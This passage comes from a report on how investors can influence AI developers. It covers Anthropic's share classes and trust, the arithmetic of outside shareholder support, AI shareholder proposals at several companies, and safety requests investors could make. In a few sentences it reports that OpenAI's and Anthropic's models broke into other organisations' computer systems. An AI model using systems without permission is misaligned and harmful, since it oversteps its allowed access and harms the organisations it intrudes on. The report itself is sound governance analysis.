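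OpenAI's history also shows that legal control can fail under pressure. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Investors could not vote to bring him back, but they pressed the board while employees revolted. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, so investors did not overturn a safety decision. But a board that tried to stop a profitable release could face the same pressure from investors and staff. Investors had this influence partly because employees wanted the same thing, and a fund that asked OpenAI for more caution could not count on employees' support.

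### Anthropic's five classes of share

Until 2026 Anthropic's founders had no extra votes. They sought extra votes before the IPO, partly to insulate themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

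Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its preliminary prospectus, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
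| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. The single Class F share determines the result whenever the founders agree. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any such vote.

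Issuing more shares doesn't weaken this control, because Class F always carries 50.1% of the votes, whereas Zuckerberg's percentage falls slightly when Meta sells new Class A shares. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the controlling vote.

The founders actually have more than 50.1%, because they also own Class A shares, about 240 million each. A rough estimate is possible from the published figures:

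1. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. This implies about 17 billion shares before the IPO and about 18 billion after it.
2. The seven founders' 1.7 billion shares are therefore about 9% of the total.
3. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, which leaves at most two-thirds in Class A.
4. The founders thus own about 14% of Class A, which carries 49.9% of the votes. This gives them roughly another 7%.

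In total, the founders probably control about 57% of the general vote.

Business partners have kept buying shares without votes. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought about $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the IPO (Anthropic, 2026). If one of them sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes, but those votes would be part of the existing 49.9%, not an addition to it.

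### The trust, and who can overrule whom

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Its job is to help Anthropic balance profit against its public purpose. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the IPO. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and shareholders have no part in the choice.

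*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can advise, but its main power is over who sits on the board. Because a board can dismiss a chief executive, the trust could in principle replace the four directors it selects with people willing to remove Dario Amodei. Zinner notes that one of those four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trust may be able to fill only three entirely as it chooses.

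*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the rules just before the IPO, reports that Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain plans, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This would give the trust's directors time to object. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) also reported that the trust can block important decisions, but that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms that govern it.

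It is less clear whether anyone can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule it if the employees agree, which would explain why employees have their own class of share. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. Investors who regard the trust as a safeguard should find out how large a majority it takes to remove it.

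Ordinary shareholders can decide a vote only in unusual circumstances. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as Class A. A serious split among the founders over safety could therefore let investors decide. The Class F share also disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so investors could replace only about a third of it in any year.

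Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but sees it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. The current trustees' careers give this view some support, since none of them became known for AI safety research. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. They may still be excellent judges of board members.

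Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also gives its directors more freedom. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, draws a comparison with Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says an ordinary board would have had to accept such a high offer even if it distrusted Musk, while the board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

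To sue the board over how it balances these interests, shareholders must hold at least 2% of the company, or $2 million of shares if it is listed. A pension fund could easily own $2 million of Anthropic. But courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so the fund would have a good chance of winning only if the board had almost entirely ignored the public purpose.

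### How to calculate outside support

At a company that its founders control, the published result of a vote says little about what other investors think. A more useful figure is outside support, the share of votes for a proposal after removing the votes of founders and other insiders. If all the insiders vote against, the formula is:

outside support = *F* ÷ (100 − *I*)

Here *F* is the percentage of all votes cast for the proposal and *I* is the percentage that insiders cast. Suppose insiders cast 51% of the votes and a proposal receives 12%. Outsiders cast the other 49%, so outside support is 12 ÷ 49, or about 24%.

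Founders nearly always vote, while many small shareholders don't, so *I* should be the insiders' share of the votes cast. If only 80% of the outside votes in this example were cast, insiders would cast about 57% of all votes, and a 12% result would mean that about 28% of the outside votes cast were in favor.

The table applies the formula to each listed company, assuming that everyone votes and all insiders vote against the proposal. It also shows how much outside support the proposal would need to reach 25% overall, the highest of Rule 14a-8's thresholds for refiling.

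| Company | Insiders' votes | Outside support behind a 12% result | Outside support needed for 25% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Under 1% | 12% | 25% |
| Amazon | About 9% | 13% | 27% |
| Alphabet | About 52% | 25% | 52% |
| Anthropic | About 57% | 28% | 58% |
| Meta | About 61% | 31% | 64% |
| SpaceX | About 79% (before listing) | 57% | Impossible |

The refiling rule counts founders' votes like any others. A proposal at Meta could win the support of most outside investors and still fall short of 25% of the vote. SpaceX could eventually exclude a proposal that every outside investor supported.

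Outside support of 24% does not oblige the board to act, but it can still be useful. Funds that voted for the proposal learn that others did too, which makes a joint letter or a second attempt easier to organise. Managers who already favour the change can cite the result internally. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis has expected boards to respond when at least 20% of votes go against management, and has looked at outside votes separately where share classes have unequal rights. Its move to client-specific advice will probably weaken the pressure on boards.

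These effects depend on someone calculating and publishing the level of support among outside shareholders. A company with a controlling founder will report that 88% of votes were against the proposal, so proposers should calculate outside support themselves and say which insiders' votes they excluded and what turnout they assumed.

### What investors in private developers can demand

A private company does not have to send its investors a proxy statement or print their proposals. Investors have to rely on the rights they negotiated before investing, and a small investor may have none.

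Before Anthropic's IPO, holders of its voting preferred shares, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, elected one of its seven directors. loops reports that the charter gave this director little extra power except over issuing certain new shares. An earlier version required either this director or 61% of the board to approve some matters, but those matters were listed in a confidential agreement. A separate agreement on investors' rights was not public either.

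Anthropic's preferred shareholders lost their guaranteed board seat when the company went public. The founders control the general vote, which now elects all the directors that the trust does not choose. In exchange for the seat, investors gained published accounts, a market for their shares and stronger legal claims over misleading statements. An investor who wanted to question Anthropic about safety probably had a better route through the preferred shareholders' director than Class A holders now have through any vote.

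Shareholders in private companies often sign investment contracts that waive their right under Delaware law to inspect company records. OpenAI's investors can attach conditions to new money, as SoftBank did, but they can't threaten to replace a director.

Many people invest in private developers through a fund that owns the shares, sometimes through a second fund. Because they hold no shares in the developer themselves, they have no right to question it. Their fund manager normally sends them valuations and yearly accounts, which are unlikely to cover safety tests or incidents. In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that would have required private funds to report more about fees and performance, but not about AI safety, and a federal appeals court struck them down in 2024.

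A pension fund with a lot of money to invest could ask its manager to agree in their contract to pass on reports of serious incidents. The fund has to ask early, because a manager who has already promised the developer confidentiality may be unable to share anything.

Clients of funds sold to the general public can find out more. US mutual funds must publish their votes at listed companies once a year, so a saver can check how a manager voted on an AI proposal at Meta. The funds also publish their holdings, including any stake in a private developer and its estimated value. These disclosures don't cover what the manager asked in private meetings.

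### Is founder control good or bad for safety?

Founder control prevents investors who want more safety from forcing a company to act, but it also lets founders who want more safety resist investors who want faster growth. Its effect on safety therefore depends on whether the founders or the other shareholders are more cautious, which can change.

The protective effect seems more important at Anthropic at present. Amodei has publicly called for slower development, and the company has given up government business by restricting how the military could use its models. Investors with a majority of the votes might have replaced directors who allowed this. KSL describes the structure as insulating Anthropic from investors so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity.

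But founders' good intentions may not last. Google's 2004 IPO prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil". According to ABC News, critics have since accused the company of abandoning it, although the motto was never legally binding. Page and Brin have held enough votes throughout to overrule any investor who objected to an ethical but costly decision. If the critics are right, Google abandoned the motto under its founders' control, without outside shareholders forcing it to.

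Founders have reasons to hurry, including competition, ambition and the fortunes they hold in one company. The pledges by Anthropic's founders reduce what they would gain personally, but a higher share price would mean more money for the causes they support. Sharma suggests investors test whether the authority to pause a release would hold after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that test as a listed company.

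Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, Anthropic's founders also face a check from a body of trustees that they do not formally control, which elects most of the board. This check depends on the trustees being independent and willing to use their power. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. Anthropic has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board committee that receives notice of new trustees.

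Investors in Meta and SpaceX have no comparable body to appeal to. Zuckerberg can ignore shareholders who complain that he spends too much on AI as easily as those who ask about its dangers. But if an investor persuaded him that a precaution was worthwhile, he could adopt it without anyone else's agreement, and shareholders who disliked the cost could not vote him out.

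## What have investors asked AI companies for, and what did they get?

Investors have mostly asked for reports on responsible AI, covering subjects such as misinformation, human rights, personal data and data centres' energy use. Most of their proposals have lost by wide margins, though some companies have changed a policy or a board committee's duties after private talks. Very few investors, and possibly none, have used a shareholder proposal to ask a frontier developer how it would keep control of its models.

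### How many proposals, and how much support

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the two main proxy advisers, has studied AI proposals at US companies from 2022 onwards. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* explains that ISS counted any proposal that dealt with AI, as well as proposals at companies whose business depends heavily on it. This definition is so broad that an ordinary climate proposal at Alphabet could qualify. Most of the proposals concerned social questions such as child safety, surveillance and jobs. In 2025 the number of AI proposals on ballots held up, although environmental and social proposals overall fell sharply.

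*Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, by Makinde and Lee, counted about 55 AI proposals in the United States and Canada across 2024 and 2025. Human rights was the most common theme, with 14. Makinde and Lee work for SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that engages with companies on behalf of pension funds and other investors.

Shareholders filed 18 AI proposals at US companies in the first half of 2026, and 13 reached a ballot, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026). Those 13 were about 8% of the 162 environmental and social proposals on ballots, a total that had fallen from 239 a year earlier and 389 the year before that.

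*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, covers Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which receive most AI proposals. It reports that the number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time, while average support kept falling. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) cites much higher support for shareholder proposals overall, using figures from Broadridge, which processes shareholders' votes.

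| Average support | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (Glass Lewis) | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| AI proposals at all US companies (ISS) | n/a | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| All environmental and social proposals (ISS) | 15.5% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| The same, without those from conservative critics of such policies (ISS) | n/a | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| All shareholder proposals (Broadridge) | n/a | 24.3% | 27.9% |

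Support for AI proposals fell in 2026 even though support for other progressive proposals recovered slightly. But the gap between 7.8% and 27.9% exaggerates how unpopular AI proposals are. About half of the proposals submitted in 2026 were about corporate governance, and those usually get far more votes. Broadridge also analyses only shares held through brokers and banks, which probably leaves out many founders' shares. Even for proposals on political spending alone, Broadridge reports average support of 42%, while ISS reports 27.5%.

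Founders' votes lower average support for AI proposals in particular, because so many of those proposals go to Alphabet and Meta. But founders' votes don't explain the decline since 2024. That year, a proposal on AI misinformation at Alphabet won 45.7% of outside votes, according to Makinde and Lee. In 2026, a proposal on the same subject won an estimated 28.6%.

Mishra offers several reasons why support for environmental and social proposals has fallen since 2022. More proposals now contain detailed instructions for companies, large companies publish more information than they used to, and some investors fear a political backlash. All of these reasons could also apply to AI.

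### Alphabet and its government customers

Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals on 5 June 2026. Proposal 11 attracted the most attention. In it, Zevin Asset Management, a US firm that specialises in socially responsible investing, asked for a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let governments use Google's cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship, profiling or targeting. Zevin's main example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government.

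According to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), Marcela Pinilla of Zevin wanted to know whether Google could see how a government was using its tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Investors were also uneasy because in 2025 Google had dropped a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance technology.

The proposal, which PRI (the Principles for Responsible Investment) published, included the financial argument that breaches of EU data protection law can bring fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. For Alphabet, which had revenue of $403 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $16 billion.

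More than 40 investors, who together manage $1.15 trillion, backed the request, but they directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. They wrote to Alphabet in April to ask for a meeting after it opposed the proposal. The board said Alphabet already had a thorough privacy framework and published enough about it.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, then announced that it would vote for the proposal. It said it supports well-founded requests for reasonable disclosure when a company's reporting does not meet NBIM's needs as a financial investor.

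The proposal won 6.0% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results, estimates support among outside shareholders at 18.5%, assuming that every Class B share was voted against the proposal. Those shares carried about 68% of the votes cast. The backers had not expected to win but hoped that pressure would lead Alphabet to review its practices.

Five other proposals on the ballot also had something to do with AI.

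| Request to Alphabet, June 2026 | Lead proponent | Reported support | Estimated outside support | NBIM's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | 37.6% | Against |
| Report on AI misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% | For |
| Report on climate goals and AI's energy use | Trillium | 7.3% | 22.6% | Against |
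| Report on government use of cloud and AI (Proposal 11) | Zevin Asset Management | 6.0% | 18.5% | For |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | SHARE, for a church pension plan | 3.7% | 11.5% | Against |
| Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4.6% | Against |

The most popular of these requests came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group with no large coalition behind it. The request concerned the improper use of other people's data, an issue over which Anthropic had already agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. That payment may have made the risk easy for investors to recognise, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a proposal on the same subject won only 13.4% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2025.

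Alphabet could exclude even this proposal in 2027, although more than a third of outside votes seem to have supported it. Shareholders had also voted on it in 2025, so under Rule 14a-8 it needed 15% of the vote this time to qualify again, and it fell short.

### Who on Alphabet's board oversees AI?

The audit committee proposal matters for AI safety because it concerned who on the board is responsible for AI risk in general. SHARE filed it jointly with Parnassus Investments, a US asset manager, and PFA Pension, a Danish pension fund (SHARE, 2026). They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's duties in October 2025, leaving no committee clearly responsible for them. They also pointed out that Meta, Microsoft and others had already put a board committee in charge of AI.

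Alphabet's board answered that its directors had enough technical knowledge and that it had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee met once that year. Alphabet had agreed to create such a committee in mid-2025, when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust compliance, and the lawsuit explains the committee much better than the proposal does. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* still calls the proposal the only one of the ten that could be said to have influenced the company, since the committee appeared before the vote.

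NBIM voted against the proposal because it saw no significant gap in how Alphabet managed the risk. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to tell a board how to divide up its work unless someone has identified a clear problem, and that some may think audit committees are already overloaded. Support was even lower at Amazon, where a proposal for an AI advisory council focused on workers won 0.001% of the vote.

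### Microsoft and the use of its cloud in war

Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its published vote results are close to the level of support among outside shareholders. According to Microsoft, 26.3% of votes on 5 December 2025 favoured a report on whether its human rights checks were effective, and 27.5% favoured a report on its data centres in countries with serious human rights problems. A request for a report on censorship by generative AI received 0.7%.

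A Catholic religious order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, led the campaign for the report on human rights checks. Its members and other shareholders worried that armies and other customers might misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence of harm. After press reports in August 2025, it reviewed the work again and found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit that September, before the shareholders voted.

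In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of the second review. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the proposal's supporters object that the summary does not explain how Microsoft investigated or whether the military used the data to choose targets. The same order has filed the proposal again, with 55 other shareholders. Together they hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's group. Shareholders will vote on 8 December 2026, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting*.

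Investors wanted more information from Microsoft and eventually got some. It is hard to say how much the vote contributed, because journalists had also exposed the misuse, employees had protested, and Microsoft had promised to share its findings. The 26% vote in favor probably made that promise harder for Microsoft to ignore.

An earlier Microsoft case has the same problem. In December 2023 Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, asked the company for an annual report on the risks of AI misinformation. The proposal won 21% of the vote, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft published its first transparency report on responsible AI five months later, but it had promised the White House such a report in July 2023, so it would probably have published one anyway.

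The clearest success came in 2021, when Microsoft agreed to commission an outside review of how its work for US law enforcement and immigration agencies affected human rights, and shareholders withdrew a proposal in return. The law firm Foley Hoag did the review, and Microsoft published it. The investors got the document they had asked for without a vote, but it covered how customers used the technology rather than whether Microsoft's models were safe.

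### Shopify and Walmart

Some investors have put AI proposals to companies that mainly use AI or build products on top of it. In June 2026, SHARE asked Shopify, a Canadian company that provides software for online shops, to adopt a responsible AI policy. SHARE was acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, which also backed the audit committee proposal at Alphabet. SHARE argued that generative AI could harm human rights and that AI agents could manipulate customers or make mistaken transactions, but Shopify's shareholders rejected the proposal, according to The Canadian Press' *Shopify shareholders shoot down proposal to create AI policy* (2026).

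Shopify's board replied that its contracts and terms of service already set clear rules on AI, and that a separate policy document would be detached from how the company works. It also called the request a "solution in search of a problem" and accused SHARE of sending the same template to every company (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*). SHARE's Dolapo Makinde answered that shareholders could not judge from the contracts how Shopify controlled its AI risks.

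Shareholders rejected the proposal on 16 June, and Shopify did not announce the vote count at the meeting. SHARE had expected to lose. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has about 40% of the votes, so even if four-fifths of the remaining votes had favoured the proposal, it would have received 48%, short of a majority.

On 4 June, Walmart's shareholders rejected a request for a report on how the company's use of AI affected the well-being of its staff. The request came from United for Respect, a group that campaigns for retail workers. Ava Williams, who works nights at a Walmart in Washington state, told the meeting that standards set by AI were causing injuries and burnout. She said workers sometimes felt pressure to skip steps such as checking for expired products.

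At a Walmart event that week, the company's head of frontline training said its approach to AI stressed responsible use and human judgement, according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026). The founding Walton family owns nearly half of Walmart's shares, so this proposal also had little chance without their support.

Neither Shopify nor Walmart agreed to what the investors wanted. Because of the proposals, Shopify's board defended its position in writing and a Walmart worker got a chance to address the company's leaders, but these are small gains for the effort involved.

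### What investors have won in private

Companies sometimes make concessions before a vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labour unions, asked several companies to publish reports on how they used AI, what ethical rules they followed and how the board oversaw it. It reached agreements with Disney and Comcast and withdrew its proposals there. Its proposals at Netflix and Apple went to a vote and won 43.3% and 37.5% support, among the best results for any AI proposal. Disney and Comcast may have agreed partly to avoid a similar result.

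SHARE reports several gains from talks with Canadian and US software companies. According to Makinde and Lee:

- Kinaxis and Open Text strengthened their human rights policies to cover harm from their AI systems.
- Cognizant made a firmer commitment to manage AI in line with its human rights policy.
- Open Text and Lightspeed added AI risk to the written duties of a board committee.

The new policies and charters are public, so it is easy to check that these changes happened, but much harder to check why. SHARE claims only that its talks "contributed" to most of the changes, and it has an interest in presenting the talks as successes because it raises money for this work. None of the four companies is a frontier developer.

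The Quebec shareholder rights group MÉDAC urged 14 Canadian companies, including banks and grocery chains, to sign the federal government's voluntary code on generative AI. Shareholders at nine of them voted the request down. At some others, including Power Corporation of Canada, MÉDAC withdrew it after talks. McLauchlan concludes that few proposals on responsible AI have led to meaningful action.

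Investors also work through coalitions. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social impact, set up the largest one devoted to AI, the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The coalition's investors managed more than $8.5 trillion in February 2024, and by 2025 it had 64 investors and 14 civil society groups. Members ask companies to publish ethical principles for AI and explain how they apply them.

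In its 2025 progress report, the coalition reported that more companies had published such principles, and that some acknowledged it had "directly enabled or expedited" the decision. The companies' acknowledgment is stronger evidence of the coalition's influence than timing alone. But the coalition chose what to report, and publishing principles is a small step.

Some large investors publish their own expectations. NBIM published its view of responsible AI in 2023, asking boards to take responsibility for AI, explain how the company uses it and manage the risks. It applied such expectations in its votes at Alphabet, supporting two requests for information where it thought the company's reporting fell short and rejecting four others related to AI where it saw no significant gap. A fund that votes this way could support a request about AI safety, but only if the proponent showed what was missing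 from the company's existing reports.

In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027 even if the SEC abolishes its shareholder proposal rule, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). The National Legal and Policy Center won this concession in a settlement, as *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports, and submitted a similar proposal to Oracle. The agreement could give some protection to investors who want to ask Microsoft about AI safety or any other subject, even if they don't share the Center's other aims.

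### How many requests concerned frontier safety?

None of the published counts includes a proposal mainly about loss of control, catastrophic misuse (such as using AI to build a biological weapon) or a frontier safety framework. A frontier safety framework, such as the OpenAI policy behind its August pause, sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

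Mishra lists 13 subjects for the AI proposals from 2022 to mid-2025. None is frontier safety, and the closest are weapons development, customers' misuse of products and board oversight. For 2026, ISS names data centres, privacy, misinformation and the workforce. The list is not exhaustive, and a proposal on another subject may mention frontier safety in passing, so the true number of proposals that raise it could be slightly above zero. Even a handful would be a small fraction of the roughly 55 proposals that SHARE counted in two years.

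Vancity's proposal at Alphabet, published by PRI, quotes a reviewer who thought that Google's video generator could create disinformation on a "catastrophic scale". Vancity was worried about people believing false videos, not about Google losing control of a model.

The request closest in substance to AI safety was MÉDAC's call for companies to sign the Canadian code, which covers safety, human oversight, monitoring and robustness as well as fairness and transparency. But it may have gone to the wrong companies, because signing would mean much more at a company that develops advanced models than at a grocery chain.

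SHARE's advice to investors has a similar gap. Makinde and Lee suggest ten subjects to raise with companies, including board oversight, outside audits and lobbying. An investor could ask about escaped models under risk management or audits, but nothing on the list would prompt them to.

Timing is part of the explanation. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta held their 2026 meetings in May and June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Few people have yet held shares in SpaceX or Anthropic long enough to file a proposal.

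Alphabet's 2026 proposals came from religious, union-linked and socially responsible investors on one side and conservative groups on the other. Their AI proposals addressed causes they already cared about, such as human rights, jobs, the climate and political bias. No established group of filers has made loss of control over AI its main concern.

The latest filings suggest this has changed little. On 30 November 2026 SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, announced proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle for the 2027 season. It wants the companies to disclose how much revenue their AI products earn and how much they need to earn to justify the cost of their data centres. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that frontier developers themselves describe the risks to society as perhaps existential, but the proposals are about the return on investment.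 In October the group had also asked three banks to postpone Anthropic's IPO, which went ahead four weeks later.

Shareholders have until around 25 December 2026 to submit an AI safety proposal for a vote at Alphabet in 2027, because Rule 14a-8 bases the deadline on the date of the last proxy statement, which Alphabet filed on 24 April 2026. If turnout resembled that of 2026 and all Class B shareholders voted against it, a first proposal would need about 15% of outside votes to reach the 5% threshold for refiling. The misinformation and training data proposals both received well over 15% of outside votes, but the one on board oversight of AI did not.

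## What should investors ask for, and how can they check the answer?

Investors who want a developer to be safer have to ask for something that a board can decide and an outsider can check. A request to "take safety seriously" meets neither condition, because any company can reply that it already does. Investors can copy little wording from earlier shareholder proposals, since almost none of them concerned frontier safety.

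### Seven requests a board could meet

| Request | Risk it addresses | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A named person who can halt deployment | Nobody has clear power to stop a dangerous release | A published rule that gives the job title, says who can overrule the decision and records past use |
| Outside testing before release | The developer misses a danger or plays it down | A report published by the testers, stating what access they had and what the company removed |
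| Prompt reporting of incidents | Victims and shareholders learn too late to respond | A definition of an incident, a deadline in days and a public log |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Managers silence the people who see problems first | The policy, the standard exit contract and a yearly count of concerns and outcomes |
| A safety framework with stated thresholds | Managers decide how much danger to accept while a launch is waiting | Measurable limits, the action each one triggers and a record of every change |
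| Directors with relevant knowledge | The board believes whatever managers tell it | Directors' experience and training, and how often they discuss AI risk |
| Executive pay tied to safety | Bonuses reward only growth and speed | The formula in the proxy statement and any sums withheld |

Investors should ask who can overrule the person with the power to halt a release, because that power matters most when using it is expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. The Institute also considers it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, could halt deployment without the executives' agreement. A board could settle either point by adopting a page of rules.

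A useful threshold specifies a test, a result and a consequence. For example, a company might promise that if a model completes at least 5 of 20 listed network attacks unaided, the company won't release it until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. Investors can check whether a company kept that promise, which they can't do with a promise of "safeguards appropriate to the risk". Companies can also withdraw a threshold, so investors should ask for notice, perhaps 60 days, before a company loosens its safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

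Incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that four years later nobody had settled which incidents were "critical" enough to report. Investors could propose a simple definition, such as any case in which a model used a computer system without permission, even if it did no harm. The July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would qualify. The log should show both when each incident happened and when the company noticed it, because a long gap suggests poor monitoring.

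A good written policy does not prove that staff can speak freely. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but thinks the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees could lose their vested shares for criticising the company, but only after journalists had exposed the terms. Investors can ask for a blank copy of the contract that departing staff sign.

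Railpen, a British pension manager, expects companies to have board-level oversight of AI risks and to invest in training, according to its head of stewardship in *How can investors best oversee AI-related risk?* (Giblin, 2025). Expertise on the board helps less if directors hear only from managers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for outside evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards. Investors can ask when directors last met the evaluators without managers in the room.

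Pay is the hardest of the seven to get right. Makinde and Lee recommend a framework that includes rewarding responsible behaviour, but a bonus for having few incidents would give executives a reason not to report any. It would be safer to reward executives for finishing outside tests and fixing flaws on time, and to take back bonuses from anyone who hid an incident. Microsoft did something similar in 2024, when it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security after hackers had broken into its email systems. Such bonuses would do little to influence founders, though. Each Anthropic co-founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 1% rise in the share price would bring each of them about $200 million, many times any plausible safety bonus.

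### Calvello's questions for asset owners

Many asset owners hold AI companies through private equity funds and have no vote. In the Institutional Investor column, Calvello suggests five sets of questions to ask the fund managers about companies whose core product contains frontier or near-frontier AI. Calvello does not supply sample answers, so those in the table are illustrations.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
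|---|---|---|
| What are the controls, and who outside the company can verify that they work? | Names the controls and the outside tester, and attaches the latest report | "We follow industry best practice" |
| How would the fund find out that a control had failed, and how fast? | The company must tell the manager within three days, and the manager must tell investors within ten | "We would share anything significant" |
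| Who is accountable, and what could the fund lose if the AI harms a third party? | Names an executive, states the insurance cover and its AI exclusions, and estimates the effect on the fund's stake | "Our customers accept liability in their contracts" |
| Does anyone have defined authority to halt deployment, and have they ever used it? | Names the person and describes a release they delayed | "It has never been necessary" |
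| Does the company use any existing preparedness framework, even someone else's? | Names the framework and lists the parts it has not adopted | "We are developing our own" |

The bad answers may all be true. Contracts with customers can shift some liability, but they don't bind a stranger whom the system harms. If a young company has never needed to halt a release, the manager could ask it to run a drill to see how long a shutdown takes. The last question suits small companies because a firm that builds its product on another developer's model can borrow a safety framework more easily than it can write one.

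Some managers will not know the answers. Admitting this is more useful to a pension fund than a confident guess, because the fund can then make reporting a condition of its next investment.

### One request from question to evidence

Suppose a pension fund owns shares in a listed developer and wants outsiders to test the company's models before release. It could ask which independent organisation tested the latest model, what access the testers had, and where they published their conclusions.

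The company replies that it works closely with leading independent experts and rigorously tests every model before release. This could be true of a company that hired a consultancy for two days, gave it an early version of the model and kept the right to block its report. The reply also does not separate the company's own tests from the experts' work, and it contains no names or dates.

The fund thanks the company and asks narrower questions:

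1. Who tested the model, and how many days before release did they finish?
2. Did they test the version that customers received?
3. Who paid them, and do they have other business with the company?
4. Could they publish without the company's approval?
5. What did the company change because of their findings?

If the company cites confidentiality, the fund can point out that answers to the first, third and fourth questions would not help a hacker.

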